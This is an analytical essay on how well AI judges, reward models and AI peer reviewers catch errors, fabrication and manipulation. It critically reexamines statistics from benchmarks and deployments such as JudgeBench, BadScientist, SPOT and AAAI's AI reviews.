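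Zheng, Zhang and colleagues also found that, among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% of those to primary-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest Olympiad-level problems contained a wrong step. The solutions came from open models of 2024, and newer models may make fewer such errors. Still, a benchmark that labels a solution only by its final answer can mark it correct when its reasoning is wrong.

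### What a right choice says about checking

A judge that solves a maths problem itself can pick the answer that matches its own result without reading how either answer got there. Suppose it solves a share $s$ of the problems and guesses on the others. With each pair shown once, its score is

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

A judge gets the same score whether it solves the problem itself in a share $s$ of the pairs or only reads both answers and spots the error in that share. GPT-6's 93.1% corresponds to $s \approx 0.86$ in either case, so the score doesn't show whether it checked the answers or solved the problems itself.

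Solving a maths problem independently and comparing final answers takes real work and is often a sensible check. But it passes every solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step. It also has no equivalent for most research papers, because a reviewer can't rerun the study and compare the results.

The 2024 results suggest that judges rely on their own answers. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions in *JudgeBench* and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. Telling GPT-4o to write its own answer first raised its judging score in maths from 66.1% to 75.0%, but slightly lowered it in coding, where the two programs don't end in a single number that the judge can compare with its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the coding problems but picked the right program in only 64.3% of the pairs. There are just 42 coding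 pairs, so the coding results are suggestive at most.

The researchers note that models did better at judging maths answers than at solving the problems, and conclude that errors in maths are easier to identify. I don't think this follows. GPT-4o solved 58.9% of the maths problems, so it could have scored up to 79% as a judge by choosing the response that matched its own final answer and guessing on the remaining pairs. It actually scored 75.0%.

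Some *JudgeBench* pairs may need very little checking. JEV, the cheaper judge that Li, Miao and colleagues compared with GPT-6, returns only a verdict and probabilities. It scored 78.6% on the benchmark with a median response time of 0.15 seconds, and an open model of the same type scored 82.6%. These models have little time for a long calculation, though speed alone doesn't prove that they skip checks.

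JEV did about as well as GPT-6 on items where the verdict was apparent from the text, such as judging whether an answer refuses a harmful request. It trailed GPT-6 by 14.3 points in maths and 27.6 in logic puzzles, where a judge had to work something out. Items that require such work are much more useful for measuring diligence, but an overall average mixes them with the others.

### When nobody says that one answer is worse

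Asking a judge to choose between two answers reveals that one of them is worse. An editor doesn't tell a reviewer that exactly one of two papers has a fatal flaw. The judge can choose correctly by rating the worse answer only slightly lower, even if it would have accepted either answer alone.

In *OSReward* (2026), judges give one pass/fail verdict on each attempt by an AI agent at a computer task. The benchmark reports separately how many successful attempts a judge accepts and how many failed ones it catches, so leniency is visible even when a judge's average is good. *ProcessBench* has the same advantage because some of its solutions contain no error.

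*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) shows how judges behave when a tie is possible. Its benchmark has 2,205 pairs of answers in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. For each pair, a human annotator chose the better answer or a tie on five criteria (relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality) and wrote a reason for each choice.

*PRIMEAPE*'s labels are human preferences, so it does not have independently known answers. Only one annotator labelled each pair, although another person reviewed the labels. The annotators called 95.1% of the French pairs a tie on naturalness, but only 2.5% of the Hindi ones. This gap probably reflects differences between the annotators as much as differences between the answers, so I would not use the scores to rank how well judges handle each language.

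Annotators marked a tie in 94.6% of safety judgments and 72.4% of truthfulness judgments, far more often than the model judges did. On safety in Yoruba, three judges matched the human label only 6% of the time because they almost always picked a winner. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate of the twelve judges overall, at 68.8%, but always giving the most common label for each language and criterion would have scored 66.0%.

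The judges' written reasons did not indicate whether a verdict was right, because the judges also wrote coherent defences of verdicts that the annotators had rejected. When a judge disagreed with the human label, readers who saw only its reasons could identify the judge's verdict 87% of the time and the human one 2% of the time. An explanation that supports the verdict is therefore very little evidence that the judge checked anything.

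### Short items

Most of these items are also short. The average solution in *ProcessBench* has between five and nine steps, depending on the problem's difficulty, and the first error often comes early. The longest input in the tests by Li, Miao and colleagues was about 3,600 tokens, much shorter than most research papers. *OSReward* uses longer tasks but by default gives the judge the screens from only the last five steps, along with the agent's text.

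A judge that does well on thousands of such items may still lose track of a definition that changes between page 3 and page 30, or stop looking after finding a few minor faults, as some human reviewers do. These tests can't detect either failure because they present one short solution at a time.

### Whether scores predict usefulness

Developers use reward models to select the best of several answers, and benchmark scores are a good guide to how well a model does this. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each question in seven tests, covering maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills, and had each of 113 reward models choose one answer per question. The reward models' average scores on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their choices. This is encouraging but not very surprising, because choosing the best of 16 answers is nearly the same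 as the benchmark's task of choosing the best of four.

Benchmark scores predict much less about how well a reward model works in training. The researchers used each of 17 reward models to train the same language model by reinforcement learning. The worst reward models gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good language models.

Some reward models with top scores gave poor results when used to train other models. The problem was clearest when the reward model and the model being trained had different starting points, such as one built on Meta's Llama Instruct and the other on the Allen Institute's Tulu. Malik and colleagues found the same problem with other benchmarks. They recommend applying the method behind a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of downloading that reward model.

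Liu and colleagues tested only four reward models and found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) between scores on their benchmark and the quality of the models trained with those reward models, across maths, coding and safety tasks. This is weaker evidence than the strong correlation they describe. The original RewardBench had a correlation of 0.21 in the same comparison, which is indistinguishable from zero with so little data.

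*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse models in training, possibly because developers had tuned their reward models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues found a sign of such tuning when they compared scores on the benchmark's old and new versions. The two agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the team's own.

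## Audits with worthless or fabricated submissions

An auditor can easily expose a reviewer that passes everything by sending it worthless work. The auditor prepares a submission that deserves to fail, makes it look respectable and records whether the reviewer fails it. If the reviewer passes it, looking respectable was enough to pass in that case. In an extreme example from *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a program that gave the same irrelevant response to every question achieved an 86.5% win rate with a GPT-4 judge.

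### Papers with invented results

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write AI research papers without running any experiments. Given a topic, the model made up results, charted them and wrote a paper around them. Nobody had to judge whether these papers were unsound, because their findings had no evidence behind them.

Three OpenAI models from April 2025 (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed each paper from its text alone, and the researchers averaged their overall scores. To set a pass mark, they ran the same panel on 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions. A mark of 7 came closest to the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. They also used a mark of 6.667, because real papers scoring at least that much had an estimated 50% chance of acceptance.

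| Feature of the fabricated papers | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.667 |
|---|---|---|
| Very large improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% |
| One-sided comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% |
| Elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% |

(A preview page for the conference version by Jiang and colleagues gives the highest rate as 18%, but the table in the paper has 82.0%.)

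If each of the three models gives a whole-number score, an average of 6.667 is a total of 20 points and an average of 7 is a total of 21, so a single point from one reviewer separates the 82% acceptance rate from the 67%. The comparison with real papers is more informative. At a mark meant to admit about 32% of real submissions, the panel accepted 67% of the fabricated papers that claimed very large improvements. Even the least successful group of fabricated papers was accepted about as often as real papers.

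A diligent reviewer can still accept a fabricated paper. The reviewers couldn't search the literature or run code, and an honest team that had obtained the same numbers could have written the same text. Two groups of papers had weaknesses visible in the text: the gap in the proof, and comparisons that left the usual measures of uncertainty out of the main table. These groups had the lowest acceptance rates, as we would expect if the reviewers read the papers but couldn't check where the numbers came from. The comparison is loose because the study had no matching papers with a sound proof or fair comparisons.

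Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models. The closest 2026 evidence is a single task in *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), in which an AI agent reviews a manuscript and also receives its dataset. The data are fake, and the results all end in the same decimal digit. Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code detected this, but no other combination of model and software did, including Opus 4.7 in a different agent program. Since Opus 4.7 could evidently detect the pattern, its failure in the other program looks more like a missed check than a lack of ability, although with only one task the difference could be luck.

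Human reviewers also miss fabrications, including some they could have checked. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analysed 100 citations to nonexistent sources in 53 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Three to five expert reviewers had assessed each paper. The analysis covers only citations that got through review, so it provides no detection rate to compare with the AI results.

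### Concerns that did not lower the score

The AI reviewers sometimes expressed doubts about the fabricated papers. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5 to identify reviews that raised an integrity concern, then counted how often the same model still gave the paper a passing score. This rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and the type of paper.

The extreme figures come from very few papers. The published percentages are consistent with groups of 85 to 88 papers, so o4-mini's three results of 100% represent two, four and five papers. Combining the groups gives steadier figures. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentages.

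| Reviewer | Reviews raising an integrity concern | Passing score anyway |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 179 of 516 | 61 (34%) |
| o4-mini | 27 of 516 | 22 (81%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 22 of 516 | 11 (50%) |

o3 passed about a third of the papers whose integrity it had questioned. An editor who saw only the scores would not know about these doubts.

But these integrity concerns may have been a weak reason to lower a score. Jiang and colleagues later ran the panel on 100 papers, half of them real and half fabricated. In its ordinary reviews of this set, o3 raised integrity concerns 50.6% of the time, which equals its highest rate for any group of purely fabricated papers. Unless the sample was unusual, o3 must have questioned the real papers at least as often as the fabricated ones.

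Some of these concerns may have been stock remarks, which AI reviewers often make. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had models review 60 conference papers on a wide range of topics. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers. Even the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1% of papers.

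### Telling reviewers to look for fabrication

Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies on the mixed set. In one, they added a fabrication check to the ordinary review and required the model to quote its evidence. In the other, they asked only for the check. The table shows the share of papers each model flagged.

| Reviewer | Review plus check: fabricated | Review plus check: real | Check only: fabricated | Check only: real |
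|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 81.6% | 44.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 8.0% | 64.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |

Only o3 could distinguish real papers from fabricated ones reasonably well, and only when it also wrote a review. It flagged nearly everything when asked for the check alone. o4-mini also flagged many more papers when asked only for the check, but it flagged more of the real papers than of the fabricated ones. Changing the instruction mostly changed how readily the models flagged papers, as they still had only the text to judge from.

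With the added check, the panel also accepted 44% of the papers instead of 28% at the pass mark of 7. Jiang and colleagues call this increase paradoxical, but the extra acceptances could all have been real papers, because half the papers were real and the published figures don't report them separately.

It is also unclear what the models were meant to detect. *BadScientist* describes the check as looking for fabricated or unsupported content, while its project page describes it as detecting AI-generated content. These are different tasks, because a language model can write up a real experiment.

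Jiang and colleagues recommend that no paper with an integrity flag be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. This would prevent a paper from being accepted on its score alone despite a serious concern. With a reviewer like o3, though, about 45% of honest papers would need an override.

### Changing what should not matter

An audit can also leave the science unchanged and alter something that should have little or no effect on the review. Wang, Liu and colleagues did this in *When AI reviews science* (2026) with 100 ICLR 2025 papers, 25 from each of four groups ranging from rejected papers to those chosen for a talk. They added a sentence to the reviewer's instructions about where the paper came from, reworded the paper's main claims, or answered the review with a confident reply with no new evidence. The table shows the average change in score on a ten-point scale. Most of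 the 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.1 either way.

| Change | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From a world-leading lab | +0.21 | +0.29 |
| From a lesser-known institution | −0.85 | −0.59 |
| Cautious claims | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Neutral claims | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Bold claims | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Confident reply without evidence | +0.42 | +0.65 |

Changing the institution label moved the scores of identical papers about a point apart. Alharbi found no such effect, but the models in that study gave nearly every paper the same score. The method may also matter, because Wang and colleagues put the label in the instructions, where a model could reasonably treat it as information it was meant to use.

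Wang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers penalise cautious language, which fits the results for Gemini 2.5, but GPT 5.1 deducted almost as much for bold claims as for cautious ones. There is stronger evidence from newer models in the 120-paper study by Li, Wang and colleagues. Presenting a paper's novelty more cautiously lowered the overall score by 0.35 points on average, and presenting it more assertively raised the score by 0.19. Making the vocabulary and sentences simpler or more sophisticated changed the average by less than 0.02. The reviewers apparently responded to the strength of a paper's claims about its own merit, and hardly at all to elaborate prose. Human raters also favour confident wording, so the models may have learned this preference from them.

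The confident replies never lowered a score. Wang and colleagues did not test replies that contained real evidence or conceded the criticism, so any reply might have produced some of the increase. Still, the reviewers raised their scores after replies that contained no new information about the paper.

In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026), rewording abstracts raised the scores for soundness and contribution more than the score for presentation, even though rewording an abstract does not make the study sounder. Better wording can make a paper clearer, so not every increase is a failure, but the new abstracts were slightly less fluent by an automatic measure.

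*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) suggests one reason for this. Its AI reviewers echoed the language papers used to describe their own strengths instead of assessing the content independently. The same models still scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, so their scores carried some information about quality.

Baumann and colleagues had GPT models rewrite whole papers without adding experiments. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriter and reviewer, review scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Most of the edits were stylistic, but some added interpretations that the experiments did not support, and a careful reviewer should have marked those papers down.

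Whether AI reviewers favour their own style is harder to establish. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers accepted 78% of papers written by language models and 49% of those written by people, but the two sets could have differed in quality. Baumann and colleagues found that rewrites by GPT models helped more with GPT reviewers than with Claude reviewers. This could reflect a preference for their own style, but the study had no Claude rewriter for comparison.

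Li, Wang and colleagues used rewriters from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the standard instructions, GPT-5.5's scores changed by an average of −0.01 for papers it had rewritten with all the favourable changes at once, and by +0.09 for papers Claude Opus 4.8 had rewritten. The Gemini and Qwen reviewers also raised their scores more for Opus's versions. Opus's skill as a rewriter explains these results better than reviewers preferring their own style.

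### Harsh reviewers and careful ones

A harsh reviewer can reject a fabricated paper without detecting the fabrication, and some models are much harsher than others. At Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers written and reviewed by AI, GPT-5 gave submissions an average of 2.30 out of 6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them 4.23, according to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025). Both models had the same instructions and reviewed the same papers. With a pass mark of 4, GPT-5 would have rejected most of the submissions whether or not it had found anything wrong with them.

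An audit made up only of worthless papers can prove that a reviewer fails but not that it is careful. Even if the audit includes sound papers, a reviewer could spot the fakes by some pattern typical of the model that wrote them, without checking any results. Baumann and colleagues similarly treat resistance to manipulation as necessary but not sufficient for automating peer review.

Resisting deception is also a different skill from checking honest work. Someone who invents a study can make the abstract, tables and conclusions agree. An honest author who types 92% instead of 82% in the abstract leaves the correct figure in the table. A reviewer that looks for signs of fraud might never compare those two figures, and one that compares every figure could pass an invented paper because its figures all match.

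## Errors found after publication and reviewers in live use

Many honest mistakes get past peer review, and some are found later, when a reader reports a problem or the authors withdraw the paper. Researchers can give such a paper to an AI reviewer and see whether it reports the mistake. They don't have to plant an error, and the authors' admission is good evidence that the mistake is real. Conferences and public websites have also begun to use AI reviewers on new papers, and thousands of authors and reviewers have rated the results.

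### Errors that authors admitted

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers containing 91 such errors. Their sources were PubPeer, a website where readers comment anonymously on published papers, and a collection of 14,000 papers that authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv. GPT-4o filtered out complaints that didn't point to a specific place in the paper or that a reader could confirm only with outside material, such as images in another paper. Limiting the set to papers from 2024 onwards, which the models were less likely to have seen in training, left 273 candidates. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had explicitly acknowledged it and human annotators could still see it in the archived PDF. Of the 91 errors, 59 led to a published correction and 32 to a retraction.

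The models received each paper's text and images and had to list every error with its location. A report counted as a detection if it gave the right location and a judge, GPT-4.1, decided that it described the same error.

| Model, spring 2025 | Detection rate | Precision | Found in at least one of four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 21.1% | 6.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1% | 3.1% | 25.9% |
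| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 6.0% | 3.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.0% | 2.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

*Beyond Imitation* notes that models were prompted specifically to find errors and that no complete review system was tested, so these results measure ability more than diligence. But missing an error once did not prove that a model was unable to find it, since o3 found nearly twice as many errors in four attempts as in one.

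The averages also depend heavily on the mix of errors. In four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures, which make up 27 of the 91 errors. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated figures and almost none of the faulty equations.

Son and colleagues also picked out 48 errors that a reader could find from the text alone. GPT-4.1 found 0.5% of these when it had the figures and 8.4% when it didn't. Alharbi saw the same pattern with ordinary reviewing prompts. The figures helped o3, which found 34.6% with them and 25.7% without.

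### Newer scores

Newer models do much better on part of this benchmark. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) used the 26 maths and computer science papers with errors in equations or proofs, which contain 29 errors in total. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the 29 errors (55.2%) in a single pass. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), running on the same model, found 26 (89.7%).

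PAT divides a paper into segments and gives more computing time to the difficult ones. Separate agents check each segment with the whole paper as context, and a final agent merges their reports, using Google search to remove invented papers and theorems. In a paper on Banach spaces, a single pass by the same model accepted a false claim on which the main theorem depended, while PAT constructed a counterexample. As with OpenAIReview, the same model caught more errors when it followed the procedure.

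Jayaram and colleagues list these scores next to the 21.1% from the original test, which makes the progress look larger than it was. The 21.1% is o3's detection rate on all of SPOT, including the duplicated figures. PAT examines a paper many times, so a closer comparison is the 62.6% of equation and proof errors that o3 found in at least one of four attempts. The grading also differed, because the newer study accepted any logically equivalent description of an error and one of the researchers checked every grade.

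The newer models may also have had access to descriptions of the errors. SPOT's papers were recent for the models of early 2025, but a 2026 model could have trained on them and on the public notices explaining what was wrong. PAT can also search the web, where those notices are easy to find. The comparison covers only detection, so it doesn't show how many false alarms an author would have to read to get the 26 real findings.

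### When a true finding counts as a false alarm

SPOT counts every report that doesn't match a recorded error as a false alarm. The figures for o3 imply that it made about 315 reports, just under four per paper, and that about 19 of them matched recorded errors. SPOT records only 1.1 errors per paper, so a reviewer that made 315 reports and found all 91 recorded errors would still have a precision of only 29%. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, notes that SPOT's precision is not the share of a model's criticisms that are true.

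Son and colleagues treat their list of errors as complete. To support this, they asked experts to examine what o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had reported about two withdrawn papers, one in mathematics and one in materials science. In the maths paper, both models reported problems only in the one section that the real gap did not affect. In the materials science paper, o3 reported a contradiction between the best concentration given for an acid, 0.006–0.016 M, and the 0.2 M used in the experiments. There was no contradiction, because 0.2 M was the concentration before mixing.

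The experts found one error that was missing from the list. Gemini had flagged a surface area given in square centimetres per gram instead of square metres per gram, which made the value 10,000 times too small. Under SPOT's rules, this correct finding lowered Gemini's precision.

Other evidence suggests that unrecorded mistakes are common. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to search 2,500 published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and numbers that contradict a table. One model listed possible mistakes, and a second checked the list and removed any that did not seem to be real mistakes. After this check, the papers had an average of 4.66 reported mistakes each, and 99.2% had at least one.

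The researchers then took a sample of 60 papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially substantive mistake, and examined all 316 of its reports on them by hand. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%, and judged 86 of those substantive. In one 2018 paper, for example, the authors gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million. The checker couldn't search the web, so the true figure must have come from its training.

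If each of those 60 papers had one mistake on the public record and the checker found all 60, its precision under SPOT's rules would be 60/316, or 19%, but the people who examined each report put the checker's precision at 83%.

These results don't show that most of o3's unmatched reports on SPOT were correct. GPT-5 is a stronger model, and its second pass removed some false alarms. Bianchi and colleagues also counted small mistakes, including references to the wrong table, and did the checking themselves. But the gap between 19% and 83% could arise for any reviewer that finds several real mistakes in a paper with only one on record.

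Other benchmarks handle unmatched reports more cautiously. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, collected 100 maths papers with 109 errors that the authors later disclosed. They call their false-alarm count an upper bound, because the papers may contain other errors. Their method rewrites a proof as short modules with explicit premises and conclusions, then checks each one separately. It caught more errors than an ordinary judge but missed roughly 40%.

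With GPT-5.4 mini, both methods caught around 90% of the wrong steps in competition-level proofs, where annotators had labelled every step. Complete labels also make it possible to count false alarms, meaning complaints about steps the annotators marked correct. Nobody has labelled every step of 100 research papers, which would take experts far longer.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes MathErrataBench, a benchmark of 200 preprints with 717 listed issues, most of them based on the preprint authors' own later corrections. The scoring doesn't penalise reports of unlisted issues. A model therefore doesn't lose points for finding a real error that the list lacks, but it can raise its score by reporting more.

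### Errors that never reach the record

An error enters a benchmark like SPOT only if somebody notices it, locates it precisely and gets the authors to admit it. A mistake in unpublished analysis code is unlikely to meet all three conditions, as is a fabricated result whose author denies it. Duplicated figures made up so much of the initial material that Son and colleagues had to remove many of them. Their large share probably reflects what PubPeer's readers look for more than how often authors make each kind of error.

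Detection rates measured on recorded errors could be higher or lower than the rates for errors in general. Recorded errors may be easier than average to detect because a person already found them. But the original reviewers usually missed them, so the most obvious errors have already been filtered out.

The study by Bianchi and colleagues has this weakness in another form. Its confirmed mistakes are all ones that GPT-5 could find, and checking its reports can't reveal what it missed. The researchers therefore planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker caught 60% of them. Combining the figures gives a rough estimate of the real number of mistakes per paper:

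$$\frac{4.66 \times 0.832}{0.60} \approx 6.5$$

This correction assumes that the checker's precision was the same on all 2,500 papers and that planted mistakes are as hard to find as natural ones. It also leaves out any kind of mistake the checker never catches, which is Litvak's objection to this sort of correction.

If nearly every paper contains some mistake, an editor learns very little from finding one. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open-weight models whether published articles had "clear errors". All three flagged most of the articles, and Gemma 3 27B flagged almost all of them. In an informal check, some of the reported errors were not errors, and others were real but trivial, such as a missing decimal point. An editor needs to know which mistakes change a paper's conclusions, which a count of mistakes doesn't show.

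### An AI review for every paper at AAAI

The largest test in live use was at the AAAI conference in autumn 2025, where all 22,977 papers in full review received an AI review alongside at least two human ones. Biswas and colleagues built the system on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. It examined each paper in five stages, covering the paper's story (the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and whether the evidence supports the contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code in the evaluation and correctness stages and search the web in the significance stage. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft against the paper and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

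Authors and conference reviewers could answer a survey about any AI or human review of a paper they were involved with. They rated their agreement with statements about the review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Across 5,834 responses, AI reviews scored higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest difference was 0.67 points, for accurately identifying technical errors. AI reviews also scored higher for raising points the respondent hadn't considered (by 0.61), improving the research design (0.49) and being thorough (0.48).

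AI reviews did worse on the other three. Respondents thought they were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), to contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and to make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). The most common complaint in written comments was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance.

Authors are well placed to judge whether a reported technical error is real, so the 0.67 is meaningful evidence that the system found real problems. But it isn't a detection rate, and several features of the survey probably affected it.

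Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but 29% of those about AI reviews, and this difference alone could make AI reviews score higher. If authors gave every review a 0 and conference reviewers gave every review a 1, AI reviews would average 0.71 and human ones 0.35, a difference of 0.37 points (before rounding), even though nobody preferred either kind. Biswas and colleagues looked at authors and conference reviewers separately and found the preference for AI reviews stronger among authors, so the mix of respondents can't explain all of that preference. But the 0.67 and 0.48 come from the pooled responses.

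Answering was voluntary, and the 575 author responses about AI reviews cover at most 2.5% of the papers. Everyone knew which review came from the AI, and 57.8% of respondents said they had expected AI reviews to be useful.

In the study by Goldberg and colleagues, authors gave low ratings to reviews that recommended rejection. The AI reviews at AAAI made no recommendation, so they couldn't get low ratings for that reason. AAAI respondents also often complained that the AI reviews were too long, and part of the 0.48 for thoroughness could be the effect of length that Goldberg and colleagues measured.

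Among the conference reviewers, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Nearly as many (46.6%) agreed that it had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 21.3% disagreed. Only 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

Biswas and colleagues checked 1,356 citations in 100 of the system's reviews and found only one mistake, a real paper listed with the wrong venue. This confirms that the cited papers exist, but not that the reviews described them correctly.

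### The same system on planted errors

The same team tested the system on planted errors, which makes it possible to count the ones it misses. The benchmark, SPECS, contains 783 errors that GPT-5.4 wrote for 120 papers from the previous year's conference, with one planted error in each altered copy. The full system caught 63.9% of the errors, and GPT-5 with a single reviewing prompt caught 42.9%. Two people inspected 35 of the errors to judge whether a reviewer should mention them.

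| Stage the error targets | Single prompt | Full system | Both inspectors called the error worth reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35.3% | 67.3% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 56.6% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 75.5% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 76.4% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 26.0% | 44.8% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 42.9% | 63.9% | 22 of 35 |

The system misses more than a third of these errors, which a reader could not tell from the survey alone. Some of the misses may be sensible, since both inspectors considered nine of the 35 errors too minor for a review, and detection was lowest for the two categories with the fewest errors worth reporting. SPECS still gives credit for reporting minor errors, so a developer who tuned a reviewer to this benchmark could easily worsen its overemphasis on minor issues.

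Like *ProReviewer*, the system lost some findings before its final review. The significance stage caught 82 of the 154 errors, but only 69 appeared in the final reviews, so at least 13 were dropped.

### Helpful feedback that is partly wrong

Google's PAT has had live trials at two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, where authors could run it on a paper before the submission deadline. Using an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, it reviewed more than 4,700 papers. Jayaram and colleagues surveyed 124 authors from STOC and 733 from ICML.

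| Survey answer | STOC | ICML |
|---|---|---|
| Very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Mostly or entirely grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Found a theoretical error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Led to new experiments | not asked | 31% |

The last two rows are stronger evidence than the first because they describe what the authors did rather than how they felt. An author who spent hours repairing a proof had probably found a real gap in it. One STOC author reported a bug that had gone unnoticed for months and took seven or eight new pages to fix.

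Based on the first two rows, more than a quarter of the authors at each conference must have called the feedback helpful without considering it mostly factual. This is reasonable if one comment saves a paper and the false ones take only a few minutes to dismiss, but it means a developer can't use helpfulness ratings to measure false alarms.

### Votes on individual comments

Ratings of individual comments are more specific. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview, running on Claude Opus 4.6, on a public website and analysed 1,360 reviews of 1,100 papers. Users could like or dislike each comment or mark it as resolved.

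Only 690 of 27,587 comments (2.5%) received votes, with 407 likes and 283 dislikes. An AI judge sorted the dislikes by their likely reason, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels.

| Likely reason for the dislike | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 109 | 38.5% |
| Correct, but the author dismissed it | 63 | 22.3% |
| Trivial | 49 | 17.3% |
| Asked for unreasonable detail | 43 | 15.2% |
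| Error in reading the file | 18 | 6.4% |
| Unclear | 1 | 0.4% |

False alarms were the main complaint, but these votes don't show how common they were. If users who didn't vote had noticed no other false alarms, the rate would be 0.4% of all comments. Among comments that received a vote, it was about 16%. The true rate could be higher than either, since users may have ignored false alarms without voting. Also, more than a fifth of the dislikes went to comments that the judge considered correct.

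The "resolved" button is no better a measure of success. Users marked 24% of the comments they liked as resolved and 41% of those they disliked, so many apparently used it to dismiss comments they disagreed with.

### Comment counts and paper quality

In a separate study, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether weaker papers attract more AI comments. They chose groups of strong and weak papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022, using citations, acceptance decisions, reviewers' scores and a combination of the three. For every pair of a strong and a weak paper, a system was right if it made more comments on the weak one, and a tie counted as half, so guessing would score 50%.

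OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 scored 83%, averaging 22 comments on weak papers and 16 on strong ones. Nobody had trained or prompted it to predict how well papers would do, so the comments carry some information about quality.

But the scores are a poor measure of how many errors a system catches. Reviewer3 scored 80%, although it had caught only about a quarter of the planted errors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a single prompt also scored 80%, while averaging fewer than four comments per paper. A system can tell strong papers from weak ones by their overall quality without finding most of the specific errors in either.

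The test was also easier than an editor's job because it mostly compared papers at the extremes. OpenAIReview scored 94% when the groups were the papers with the highest and lowest reviewer scores. It scored 66% when the groups were accepted papers that the conference had highlighted and a random sample of rejected papers, and the confidence interval of 40% to 89% includes the score expected from guessing. The papers were several years old, so the models may have learned in training which ones became well known. Citations, decisions and reviewer scores are all human judgments, so this test is another way of measuring agreement with people.

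The study's comparison with human reviews better shows what AI reviewers miss. Across 70 papers, the human reviewers and three AI systems taken together commented on about seven of the same paragraphs per paper. The humans raised about nine further concerns per paper that no AI system did, typically about scope, novelty or motivation. They wrote 80% of all comments on these topics but only 39% of comments overall. Half the AAAI reviewers likewise thought the AI had overlooked points a human would have caught.

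### What users notice

Authors notice a false alarm because it appears in the review and they know their own paper, but an error the reviewer missed doesn't appear there. OpenAIReview's users could vote only on comments the system had made, though they could also write general feedback on a review.

At AAAI, reviewers could see some of what the AI missed by comparing its review with the others, but only if someone else had found the error. Suppose each of two human reviewers has a 29% chance of noticing a given error, as in the BMJ trial, and that their misses are independent of each other and of the AI's. Together they notice $1 - 0.71^2$, or about half, of the errors that the AI misses. Nobody who fills in the survey knows about the other half. The unnoticed share is larger if people and models tend to overlook the same things.

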